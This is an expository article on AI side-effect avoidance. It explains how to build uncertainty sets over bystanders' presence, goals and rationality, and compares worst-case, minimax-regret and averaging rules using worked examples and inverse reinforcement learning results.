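# Building uncertainty sets over other agents' goals, rationality and presence

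## Why a cautious agent needs a set of bystander models

An uncertainty set is a collection of models of the world, any of which may be the true one. An agent plans for all of them at once when it cannot determine how the world will respond to a decision. For instance, a rescue team preparing for a flood may have to plan for several layouts of blocked roads before anyone has seen which roads are blocked.

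AI safety research can use the same idea. A machine that works around people can spoil their plans just by pursuing its own task. Whether it does depends on whether anyone will come, what they will want, and how they will try to get it, which is information the machine seldom has. A bystander is a person or other agent who shares the machine's environment and whose options the machine may damage. A bystander model is a complete hypothesis about a bystander. The machine's designer could have it plan for only the likeliest bystander model, or for several, in which case the designer must decide which ones to include.

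### Decision processes and side effects

The usual mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the agent acts. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. In this total, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ usually lies between 0 and 1.

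This definition does not protect anything the reward leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase but cannot list every object of that kind, so the paper discusses penalising change in general. The simplest version penalises the distance between the present state and the starting state, but it fails because the agent would resist changes that people make. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), later methods typically measure deviation from a baseline, often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

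Amodei and colleagues also remarked that side effects are only a proxy for what people care about, which is harm to the interests of others. An agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. A penalty based on this remark lowers the agent's reward when its actions reduce what bystanders can still achieve. This is closer to the real concern than a penalty for moving vases, but computing it requires a model of the bystander.

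### Presence, goal and rationality

A bystander model has three parts. Presence is whether anyone will be there while the agent's actions still matter. The goal is what that person wants, which one can write as a reward function. Rationality is how the person turns that goal into actions, including what they know, how far ahead they plan, and which mistakes they tend to make.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the standard formal version of goal and rationality. It describes a human as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a function that maps reward functions to policies. The planner includes all the person's competence and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and the paper proves that this policy alone places no restriction on R. For any policy and any reward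 function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy; one such planner outputs the policy whatever the reward. For example, someone who walks past a key on a hook may not want the key, or may want it and never think of looking at hooks.

Methods that infer rewards from behaviour traditionally assume one known link from rewards to actions, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that the inference can be highly brittle when that link is wrong. This is the main reason to distrust any single model. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) give their robot a wide set of possible goals for each human, and it forms no belief about which goals they actually have. They still supply the model of how people behave given a goal, however, and assume that the humans are always present. A cautious robot also needs to model whether anyone is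 there, since one that never considers that a room may be empty will keep spending effort on courtesies that no one receives.

### Choosing against the worst member

Suppose the set is settled. Write U for the uncertainty set, T(a) for the task value of an action a, and L(a, m) for the side-effect penalty of that action if bystander model m is true. The worst-case rule is then:

choose the action a that maximises the minimum, over all m in U, of T(a) − L(a, m).

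The rule comes from the study of robust MDPs, where the set usually contains transition probabilities, such as all those within some distance ε of the frequencies in a dataset. The agent looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed return. Grand-Clément describes the common interpretation of this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, called Nature, then picks the member of the set that gives that policy the lowest return. In the basic model, Nature picks once and the choice stays fixed. This fits bystanders reasonably well as long as their goals and habits don't change while the agent works.

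An agent that plans for the worst can still learn from what it sees. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the set contains two models. In one model, the first action always leads to a good state and the second to a bad state, and in the other the effects are reversed. An agent that must follow the same rule on every visit can guarantee at most half the available reward, which it does by tossing a coin each time. An agent with a memory can toss the coin once, see which state it reaches, and collect the full reward from then on, whichever model is true. The set still matters a great deal when the agent must make an irreversible choice before it has seen anything, as is often the case when it decides what condition to leave a shared place in for the next person.

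Minimax regret is a close relative of the worst-case rule. For each model, it measures how far an option falls short of the best option under that model, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) traces the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes it as less conservative than the worst-case rule.

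### A distribution over other people's prospects

Work on bystander sets can best start from the formulation in *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021). Earlier side-effect penalties mostly measured how an agent's actions changed its own future abilities. *Be Considerate* instead includes other people's prospects in the agent's reward. In its basic setting, the agent acts alone until it reaches a terminal state, and others then use the environment under fixed policies. The agent has a finite set of possible value functions V for those others and a probability P(V) for each. A value function combines a person's goal and rationality into one number per state, which measures how well that person will do if the agent leaves the environment in that state. The functions may represent different individuals, several hypotheses about one individual, or a mixture, so the set need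 not specify how many people there are.

At every step before the last, the agent receives its own reward r₁ times a weight α₁. On reaching a terminal state s′ it receives

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the whole set. The weights α₁ and α₂, which the paper calls caring coefficients, fix how much the agent's own reward and the prospects of others count. The worst-case version replaces the sum with the smallest V(s′) among all value functions whose probability is above zero. With that replacement the probabilities drop out. A value function with a probability of one in a million counts exactly as much as the likeliest, and all that remains of the distribution is the list of its members.

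A further variant caps each V(s′) at its value in the initial state, so the agent is penalised for making others worse off but not rewarded for making them better off. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) compare the three versions in the conference version of *Be Considerate*, using a small grid where six agents, each with its own door, want to play with one doll. An agent that maximises the average leaves the doll near the majority. The worst-case version leaves it where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. The capped version leaves it where it was, because any move would harm one of the six.

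Another of their experiments keeps the formula fixed and changes only the value functions in it. An agent cooks with peanuts in a shared kitchen, and the next cook is allergic to them. Cleaning takes one extra step and disinfecting takes two. When the agent uses its own value functions, as though it were the next cook, it cleans, and the allergic cook cannot use the kitchen. When it uses the actual next cook's value function, it disinfects.

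The 2021 experiments include a workshop with a single key that both agents need and that can be left in only two spots. In the version where both act at once, an agent that gives the other no weight leaves with the key. It scores −24, and the other, unable to finish, scores −123. Returning the key takes one step and changes the scores to −25 and −33. The first agent loses one point and the other gains 90, so returning the key is better once α₂, the weight on the other agent's score, exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011.

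That courtesy takes the agent little effort, but only because Alamdari and colleagues gave it the knowledge it needed. They wrote the second agent's policy themselves, including the spot where it waits for the key. In most of the other experiments, they trained the later agents first and filled the distribution with the resulting value functions. Among the limitations, they write that they "have not attempted to address the issue of how to acquire" a realistic distribution, and they mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing only as possible sources. The conference version adds that an inaccurate distribution may reward behaviour that fails to accommodate others or harms them. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restates the approach with a robot chef in a student kitchen, and again starts by assuming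 the set and its probabilities.

### The key in the workshop

A smaller example, with invented numbers, isolates what the set does. A robot has finished with the only key to a shared cupboard. It can keep the key, which is handiest for its next job and has a task value of 10. It can hang the key on a nearby hook, for a value of 9, or carry it back to the office, for a value of 6. Its designer has four bystander models in mind:

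- **Model A:** nobody comes.
- **Model B:** a worker comes who needs the key and looks everywhere.
- **Model C:** a worker comes who needs the key and looks only in the office.
- **Model D:** a supervisor comes who needs the key to be out of public reach, and the public can get at both the hook and the office.

Model A differs from the others in presence. B and C have the same goal and differ only in rationality, while D has a different goal. A model's prior weight is the probability the designer gives it before the robot observes anyone.

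| Bystander model | Prior weight | Loss if the robot keeps the key | Loss if it uses the hook | Loss if it returns the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nobody | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: worker, looks everywhere | 0.30 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C: worker, looks only in the office | 0.15 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| D: supervisor | 0.05 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The hook has the highest average score over the four models. Keeping the key averages 10 − 8 × (0.30 + 0.15) = 6.4, the hook averages 9 − 8 × (0.15 + 0.05) = 7.4, and the office averages 6 − 8 × 0.05 = 5.6. This ranking of the hook first is fairly stable. With the weights of B and D fixed, C's weight has to rise from 0.15 to more than 0.375, with A's weight falling by the same amount, before the office scores highest.

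Under the worst-case rule, the choice of action depends on which models are in the set, not on their weights. The next table gives each action's lowest score as the designer adds the models one at a time.

| Uncertainty set | Keep | Hook | Return | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 10 | 9 | 6 | keep |
| {A, B} | 2 | 9 | 6 | hook |
| {A, B, C} | 2 | 1 | 6 | return |
| {A, B, C, D} | 2 | 1 | −2 | keep |

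Each added model changes the action. With C in the set, the robot makes the trip to the office for the sake of a worker who has a 15% chance of turning up. When D is added too, the robot keeps the key, as it would if it had considered nobody, because every action now loses 8 under some model and the actions differ only in task value. The workshop, prior weights and decision rule are the same in all four rows.

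The pattern also holds under minimax regret, which gives the same choice as the worst-case rule in every row. The robot's choice depends on which models the set holds, not only on how many. A robot that plans against {A, B} hangs the key on the hook, while one that plans against {A, D} keeps it, although both sets have two members.

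## Listing possible goals before anyone has been observed

A designer who has never watched the people who use a workshop can still list what they might want. Research on side effects offers several ways to write such a list. Most of this research is about agents that average or sum over the list, so the designer also has to work out what changes when the agent plans for the worst case.

### Random reward functions

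The crudest method is to draw goals at random. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. The designer supplies a finite set of auxiliary reward functions. For each function Rᵢ, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible. The penalty for an action is

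Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing. The agent subtracts a multiple of this penalty from its task reward.

Turner and colleagues made the auxiliary functions by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1, so the functions carry no information about what anyone wants. The method relies on the values of different goals rising and falling together. For example, wedging a crate into a corner makes many unrelated goals harder to reach. In a small grid world with a crate, five random functions were enough to stop the agent from wedging it.

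*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife, a collection of far larger grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measure how much it disturbs green patterns that the reward ignores. SafeLife has billions of states, too many to give each a random number, so the researchers trained a network to compress the agent's observations into one number and used that as the only auxiliary reward.

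The AUP agent caused 28% and 39% of the side effects of an ordinary agent on two of the four tasks, and about 75% and 63% on the other two. It also earned 11% more reward than the ordinary agent on the task with the 39% figure. Using more than two auxiliary functions made the results worse, and the paper does not explain why.

AUP protects only the agent's own future abilities, while Alamdari and colleagues later took the prospects of others into account. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss that the older penalties can miss. A state may stay reachable only because someone else can bring it about, while the bystander's own actions no longer make any difference. A designer can still use random reward functions as bystander goals, but must compute the value of each from what the bystander can do.

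### One goal for each state

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, used a list that is easier to interpret. They reasoned that side effects matter because someone may later want a different task done in the same place. Each possible future task is to reach one goal state, and every state is a possible goal with probability 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. A task's value from state s is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the best route to the goal takes. This value is 1 at the goal and 0 if the goal is out of reach. The agent receives a bonus proportional to the average value over all the tasks.

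This bonus alone gives the agent a reason to interfere. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. Many future tasks involve the sushi, so the agent takes it off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by adding a baseline in which the agent does nothing. In a deterministic world, each goal then counts for the smaller of its value now and its value under the baseline. The agent stopped taking the sushi, and it caused no side effects in three further tests that were small enough for exact calculation.

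### Goals as sets of states

A single state specifies every detail of the world, but people usually care about only a few. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) therefore defines a goal as a set of states. The goal "the key is in the office" contains every state in which the key is there, whatever else is true. The paper requires that every possible course of events fulfils at least one goal. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper states this as a coverage condition, which requires every state to belong to at least one goal.

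The 2026 paper also defines how well a person can attain a goal g from a state s. Write this as κ(s, g). Then:

- κ(s, g) = 1 if s is in g.
- κ(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state outside g.
- Otherwise, κ(s, g) = γₕ × the expected value of κ(s′, g), where s′ is the next state and γₕ is a discount factor.

The expectation depends on what the robot and other people do, and on a model of how this person acts when pursuing g. The result, κ(s, g), is a discounted probability of success that allows for the person's mistakes. Heitzig and Potham define a person's power as log₂ Σ κ(s, g)^ζ, where the sum is over all goals and ζ is above 1, preferably 2. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of eight goals they choose has three bits of power.

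### Replacing the average with a worst case

Both Turner papers mention maximising the minimum return over a feasible set of reward functions, but set this approach aside because it requires assuming that a designer can specify such a set. An agent that uses this worst-case rule needs one, and the lists above give different results under the rule.

A goal that nobody can reach adds nothing to Heitzig and Potham's sum. But if the agent instead maximises the lowest κ on the list, such a goal makes that minimum zero in every state, so all actions tie. The designer can avoid this by measuring each goal's loss, which is the amount by which κ falls below its baseline value, or zero if it does not fall. An unreachable goal then has zero loss and no effect.

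A second difference remains even with losses. Suppose a kitchen holds ten jars, and nobody can mend a broken one. The jars can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. One list makes each state a goal, while another has only twenty goals, "this jar is intact" and "this jar is broken" for each jar. Both lists satisfy the coverage condition. In the table, every jar starts intact and there is no discounting.

| Jars the agent breaks | Share of 1,024 single-state goals lost | Share of 20 one-jar goals lost | Largest loss for any one goal |
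|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 1 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50% | 1 |

Averaging over the goals on either list distinguishes the small accident from the large one, but taking the worst case does not, because one broken jar is enough to make some goal go from certain to impossible. Krakovna and colleagues criticised an older method, which rewards an agent for staying able to return to its starting state, for the same fault. If a task requires breaking an egg, the agent can no longer return to that state, so it loses the reward and loses nothing more by setting the kitchen on fire.

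A proof in the 2020 paper by Turner and colleagues covers a list containing every reward function with values between 0 and 1. If an agent can get from either of two states to the other with certainty in at most k steps, the optimal value of any function on the list differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and k = 3, that is about 3, where the maximum possible value is 100. If the agent cannot return to a state it has left, the loss can be the full 100, as it is for a function that gives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, provided the agent could have stayed there. With a list this broad, the worst case is mostly a penalty on irreversible changes, even trivial ones.

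The worst-case rule also reverses a preference built into Heitzig and Potham's measure. Suppose a person could attain each of two goals with probability 0.9. One action leaves the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1, and another leaves both at 0.5. With ζ = 2, the sums of the squared probabilities are 0.82 and 0.50, so the measure ranks the first action higher, although it leaves the person only one reliable option. The largest losses are 0.8 and 0.4, so the worst-case rule ranks the second action higher. A plain average ranks the two equally.

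### How finely to divide goals

When goals are averaged, splitting one into many versions gives it more weight. In the kitchen, breaking one jar makes half of the single-state goals unreachable, but only a twentieth of the one-jar goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and note that someone could exploit it to manipulate the robot. In an appendix they suggest making every state a goal, so that the world model determines the list. Their 2025 paper had rejected single-state goals because they are too specific for complex environments and because the list changes whenever the designer adds detail to the world model.

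Under the worst-case rule, adding exact copies of a goal changes nothing, although splitting a model does matter if the designer drops models below a plausibility threshold. How specific the goals are also matters. A single goal that contains every state satisfies the coverage condition, but no action can damage it, so the agent follows task value alone. If the goals instead fix the position of every object to the centimetre, almost every action completely ruins one of them. The largest loss is then the same for all these actions, and the agent again follows task value alone. Coverage alone therefore guarantees little protection. The designer has to distinguish goals by differences that would matter to someone, such as whether a worker can find the key.

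### Putting goals on a common scale

Multiplying a reward function by 100 doesn't change which choices are best, but it makes every loss 100 times larger. AUP deals with arbitrary units by dividing the penalty by the total value of the auxiliary functions when the agent does nothing. This cancels any factor that all the functions share, but if only one function is in larger units, it still dominates both the penalty and the divisor.

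This matters much more in a worst case, as the key in the workshop shows. Let d be the supervisor's loss under model D when the key is on the hook or in the office. In the original tables, d was 8. With all four models in the set, the lowest score is 2 for keeping the key, 6 − d for returning it, and at most 1 for using the hook, so the robot returns the key if d is below 4 and keeps it if d is above 4. Under the weighted average, the robot uses the hook until d exceeds 28, because model D has a weight of only 0.05.

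Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids the problem of units because κ always lies between 0 and 1. They note that this prevents a "utility monster", someone whose unbounded utility outweighs everyone else's, from dominating the total. The workshop example follows the same convention, with a loss of 8 for any bystander who fails completely. However, all failures then count equally, so a person who cannot find a mug loses as much as one who cannot find an inhaler. The designer can weight the goals by importance, but a worst case is as sensitive to those weights as it is to units.

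### Goals that conflict with the others

The designer added Model D, which has a 5% chance of being true, to protect one more person. But Model D conflicts with both workers' goals, and adding it made the robot keep the key instead of returning it. Under the original weights, this raises the average loss to bystanders from 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 to 8 × 0.45 = 3.6.

The same thing happens whenever each available action completely defeats at least one goal on the list. A broad list makes this likely. For example, if the designer writes one goal for each place the key could be, the coverage condition requires one for "the robot has the key", which conflicts with the workers' goals just as D does.

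Keeping a key from the public is a legitimate concern, so D's conflict with the other models is not enough reason to leave it out. The designer can first look for an action that satisfies everyone. Suppose the office has a drawer that workers can open and the public cannot, and using it has a task value of 5. The drawer scores 5 under all four models, so the robot chooses it. To protect the supervisor, the robot gives up only one point of task value compared with leaving the key elsewhere in the office. If no such action exists, the worst-case rule cannot settle the conflict, and the designer must decide whose goal has priority or go back to using weights.

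A list of goals that contains every possible set of states also contains the opposite of every goal, including "the worker never finds the key". Spiteful goals like this are easier to exclude than some other conflicting goals, because a designer can remove them on moral grounds without observing anyone.

### Staying agnostic about actual goals

Heitzig and Potham make their robot ignore people's actual goals because, they argue, goals change, behaviour does not identify them uniquely, and predictions of them will always be uncertain. Using a broad list of possible goals also requires no data about particular individuals and keeps the robot from acting on a mistaken idea of what someone wants. In their 2025 experiment, a person in a small grid world was stuck behind a locked door, and the robot treated every open cell as a possible goal for that person. In all five training runs, the robot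 learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Yang and colleagues provide some indirect support. They trained assistants to help one user while a bystander, whom the training objective ignored, moved around the same grid. Some assistants inferred the user's goal, while others increased the user's empowerment, meaning how much the user's actions affect future states, without considering any goal. When the assistants could move any box and freeze the bystander, the goal-inferring assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts and the empowerment-increasing assistants did so in 27%. When they could move only adjacent boxes, the two kinds did not differ significantly. Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers calculated the user's empowerment. They assumed that the bystander moves at random, which gave the empowerment-increasing assistants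 less reason to freeze the bystander.

However, protecting unspecified options can leave the user worse off. In a further test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The bystander gained in 52% of the 106 layouts where the user-only version had done harm, with no significant effect in the rest. But the user collected significantly less reward.

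Ignoring evidence can also defeat the purpose of the list. Suppose the key could go in any of twenty places, including the robot's own grip, and the designer treats each as an equally likely goal, with a loss of 8 if the key is anywhere else. Every place then has the same average loss, 7.6, so the losses don't affect the choice and the robot keeps the key. Now suppose a sign says that keys belong in the office, which makes it 90% likely that the next person wants the key there. Returning the key has an expected score of 6 − 0.8 = 5.2, compared with about 2.0 for keeping it, but a robot that ignores the sign still keeps it.

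Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course, in which the robot starts with no view about people's goals and gives some of them more weight as it learns. Krakovna and colleagues likewise propose learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback. Either change would help an agent that averages over possible goals. Under the worst-case rule, the robot would keep the key even if the sign were 99.9% reliable, because every action still completely defeats some goal on the list. Evidence changes the robot's choice under that rule only if the designer uses it to remove goals from the list.

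## Narrowing goals and rationality from observed behaviour

The most common evidence for ruling out goals is a record of what people did. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such a record. Its methods usually return a single function, but many functions can explain the same behaviour, and an uncertainty set needs to include all of them.

### The feasible reward set

Let J(π, R) be the expected total reward of a policy π under a reward function R, and let J*(R) be the most that any policy could earn. If an observer knows a person's policy π and assumes it is optimal, the feasible reward set is

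{R : J*(R) − J(π, R) = 0}.

It contains every reward function under which the person could not have done better. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, also define the set for a person who falls short of the best by some amount in a known range [L, U]:

{R : L ≤ J*(R) − J(π, R) ≤ U}.

Suppose a bystander crosses a hall every day, leaves by one of two doors, and values the left door x more than the right. If they always go left and choose optimally, any x of zero or more is feasible. If they go left on 80% of days and choose optimally, x must be exactly zero, because an optimal agent mixes only between equally good actions. A robot that relied on this would conclude that it could block the left door without harming anyone.

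Now suppose the bystander may fall short by between 0.1 and 0.5 a day. Their shortfall is 0.2x if they prefer the left door and 0.8|x| if they prefer the right, so x can lie between 0.5 and 2.5 or between −0.625 and −0.125. The second interval describes someone who prefers the right door but picks the left one four days in five. A bound on the size of people's mistakes therefore does not always show which option they prefer.

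Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit recipe for the members of the set when the person is optimal. Choose any value V for each state at each time step, and any non-negative number A for each action the person never takes. Then the reward for an action is

V(present state) − expected V(next state) − A,

where the last term applies only to actions never taken. Every feasible reward function has this form. The free choice of A means that behaviour shows an avoided action to be no better than the chosen one, but not how much worse it is. That leaves the size of the side-effect penalty open.

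### Errors in the observed policy

In practice, the observer estimates both the person's policy and the transition probabilities from data. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the resulting error in the rewards is at most the sum of two parts, one for each estimate. They also require every truly feasible reward function to have a close counterpart in the estimated set, which they compare to recall, and every function in the set to be close to a truly feasible one, which they compare to precision. For a cautious robot, poor recall means leaving someone unprotected, while poor precision means protecting goals that nobody has.

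Metelli and colleagues found that the only part of the policy estimate that matters is whether the person ever takes a given action. Suppose the bystander goes right on 5% of days. An observer who watches for ten days has a 60% chance of never seeing this, and would then accept every x ≥ 0 when only x = 0 is feasible. That set is too large but still contains the true value. But if the bystander always goes left and a faulty sensor records one exit to the right, the set shrinks to x = 0 and excludes any real preference for the left door.

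Metelli and colleagues also proved how much data the task needs when the observer can query any situation at will. Take H time steps, S states and A actions, and ask that the estimated set be accurate to within η, with a probability of at most δ of failing. On the hardest problems of that size, any method needs a number of samples of at least the order of

H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/η²,

and sampling every situation equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. With 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about four billion, before a constant factor. Nobody will watch a bystander for that long, so the designer has to supply much of this information, such as how the doors and corridors work.

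The guarantee also fails for some natural restrictions on the rewards, such as requiring them to depend only on the state, as they do when a goal is a set of states. In an example based on theirs, a person chooses a lift that reaches a particular floor 50.1% of the time over one that reaches it 50% of the time, so they must like that floor at least as much as the alternative. If the observer estimates the first figure as 49.9%, the same choice implies that they like the alternative at least as much as that floor. A designer can guard against this by computing the feasible set for every transition model within the margin of error and keeping all the results.

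### Grading reward functions instead of sorting them

Lazzati and colleagues proved that large environments make the feasible set impractical to learn, even if a few known features determine the rewards and transitions. In their proof, the person chooses between two actions in each of S states. The first action earns the same unknown reward θ in every state, and the second earns nothing. If the person always takes the first action, θ can be anything from 0 to 1, but if they take the second in even one state, θ must be 0. A learner that has skipped one state cannot tell which set is correct, so it may need to observe the person in all S states. The same holds for the version with a range [L, U].

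Their alternative is to grade each reward function by the shortfall J*(R) − J(π, R). Suppose someone eats a muffin when cake is also available. One reward function gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1, while another gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1. If the eater is assumed to be optimal, neither function is feasible, but the first has a shortfall of 0.01 and the second a shortfall of 1. The observer accepts every function whose shortfall is at most a threshold Δ. With this method, one unobserved state changes the grade only slightly. In environments with suitable features, the amount of data required depends on the number of features rather than the number of states.

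If the person is optimal, the accepted functions are exactly the feasible set with L = 0 and U = Δ. So raising the threshold to cope with limited data has the same effect as assuming the person makes larger mistakes.

The method accepts or rejects one reward function at a time, which suits a designer who already has a list of candidate goals. If the estimated shortfalls are accurate to within η, accepting every function with an estimated shortfall of at most Δ + η keeps all those whose true shortfall is at most Δ and none whose true shortfall exceeds Δ + 2η. An agent that plans for the worst case should usually err towards keeping too many functions, because it won't plan for a goal that was wrongly removed.

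### Learning from several imperfect people

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) narrow the set by watching several people, none of whom need be optimal. The designer declares an upper bound U on each person's shortfall, computes a feasible set for each person, and keeps only the reward functions that belong to every set. Adding a person never enlarges this intersection. They also prove that the intersection can come close to the set an optimal person would have given, even if nobody in the data is close to optimal, provided that the people's combined knowledge covers enough of the task.

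The researchers tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each simulated person knew only one shortcut. Under the reward function inferred from one person, the truly best policy fell short by 0.389 on average. With 20 people, the shortfall was 0.043. A standard method that fits one reward function to the pooled data hardly improved, going from 0.564 to 0.550. The scores of 0.389 and 0.043 are for a single function that the researchers selected from each intersection because it most favoured the demonstrators over a baseline policy. They therefore show that the set contains a good candidate, but not that the whole set is small.

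The result depends on the declared bounds. The theorems assume that the intersection contains the true reward function, but it may not if a bound is too low. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high values and lowering them while monitoring performance on validation data. A designer modelling bystanders will seldom have such data, because collecting it would require measuring how well the robot serves goals that nobody has stated.

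The method also assumes that everyone shares one reward function, but bystanders often don't. Suppose one person always leaves by the left door and another always by the right, and the designer gives each a bound of 0.2. The first person's set is x ≥ −0.2 and the second's is x ≤ 0.2. The intersection of the two sets describes someone who barely cares which door is open, although both people may care strongly. When people's goals may differ, the designer should keep a separate set for each person and have the robot plan against all of them.

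### The noisy-choice model

Stating a range [L, U] limits how much a person's mistakes cost them but not which mistakes they make. The usual way to be more specific is the noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people take better actions more often. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, then

P(a | s) = exp(λQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(λQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly the person favours better actions. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach perfect choice.

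For the two doors, the model gives P(left) = 1/(1 + exp(−λx)), where x is how much more the bystander values the left door than the right. If the bystander goes left on 8 days in 10, then λx = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, so x is 1.39 if λ = 1. If λ may lie anywhere from 0.5 to 5, x lies between 0.28 and 2.77, because a careful person with a slight preference can go left as often as a careless person with a strong one.

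Watching the doors for longer gives a more precise estimate of the product λx but can't separate λ from x, because doubling every value and halving λ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Other choices by the same person can help if λ stays the same. If they take the lift over the stairs 60% of the time, λ times the difference in value between the two is about 0.41, so the difference between the doors matters to them roughly 3.4 times as much. A designer who knows how much they value the lift over the stairs can then work out both x and λ. Without that knowledge, the size of the loss remains uncertain by a factor of ten.

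### Keeping goals and rationality together

The evidence supports only pairs of λ and x whose product is 1.39. Storing the result as two separate ranges, λ from 0.5 to 5 and x from 0.28 to 2.77, would also allow many pairs that contradict the evidence. The table shows the four extreme combinations. The last column gives the person's average loss if the robot blocks the left door, with the right door worth 0.

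| λ | x | Predicted share of days left | Fits the 80%? | Loss if left door is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 80% | yes | 2.22 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 80% | yes | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 53% | no | 0.15 |
| 5 | 2.77 | 99.9999% | no | 2.77 |

Suppose blocking the door would save the robot work worth 2.5. Over the pairs that fit the observed behaviour, the largest loss is 2.22, so under the worst-case rule the robot blocks the door. Over the freely combined ranges, the largest loss is 2.77, so the robot leaves the door clear. That larger loss comes from a pair under which the person would have gone right only about once in a million days.

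Suppose the robot could leave an unseen spill behind the right door, causing a loss of 10 to anyone who goes that way. The expected loss is 2 for every pair that fits the evidence. The combined ranges allow it to reach 4.65, because they include a person who goes right 47% of the time. Combining the ranges freely never removes the true pair, so it errs towards a larger set. But a larger set can lead the robot to act as though nobody were there, as in the workshop key example.

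A small sample only roughly determines the relation between λ and x. Someone who goes left 53% of the time has about a 7% chance of going left on exactly eight days out of ten, compared with 30% for someone whose true rate is 80%. After ten days the designer should therefore keep all the pairs in a band around the curve λx = 1.39. The width of the band depends on how implausible a pair must be before the designer excludes it. The pair in the last row of the table lies far outside any reasonable band.

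The same link exists between goals and foresight. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) extends the feasible reward set to pairs of a reward function and a discount factor. Suppose someone takes a prize worth 1 that is one step away and ignores another that is five steps away. They may value the distant prize at 3 and have a discount factor of 0.7, or value it at 0.5 and have a discount factor of 0.99. Someone who valued it at 3 with a discount factor of 0.99 would have gone for it. If the robot moves the distant prize closer, a person who values it at 3 with a discount factor of 0.7 will take it, but one who values it at 0.5 will not, so the robot needs to keep track of which discount factor goes with which goal.

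### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

So far λ has been positive. If λ can be negative, the bystander's behaviour also fits someone who prefers the right door and systematically chooses the worse option. Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this by defining, for any planner p, a planner −p that treats a reward function R as p would treat −R. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R). Any behaviour that fits a worker who wants the key and looks for it sensibly therefore also fits a worker who wants never to find it and pursues that goal as badly as possible.

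Scientists usually reject explanations like the second one because they are needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether complexity could rule it out here, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. They assumed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the two pairs are about equally simple.

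Other unwanted explanations are close to the simplest possible. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by reflex, and another is that their only desire is to do exactly what they do at each moment. A program for either needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because running an explanation's planner on its reward function must produce the same behaviour.

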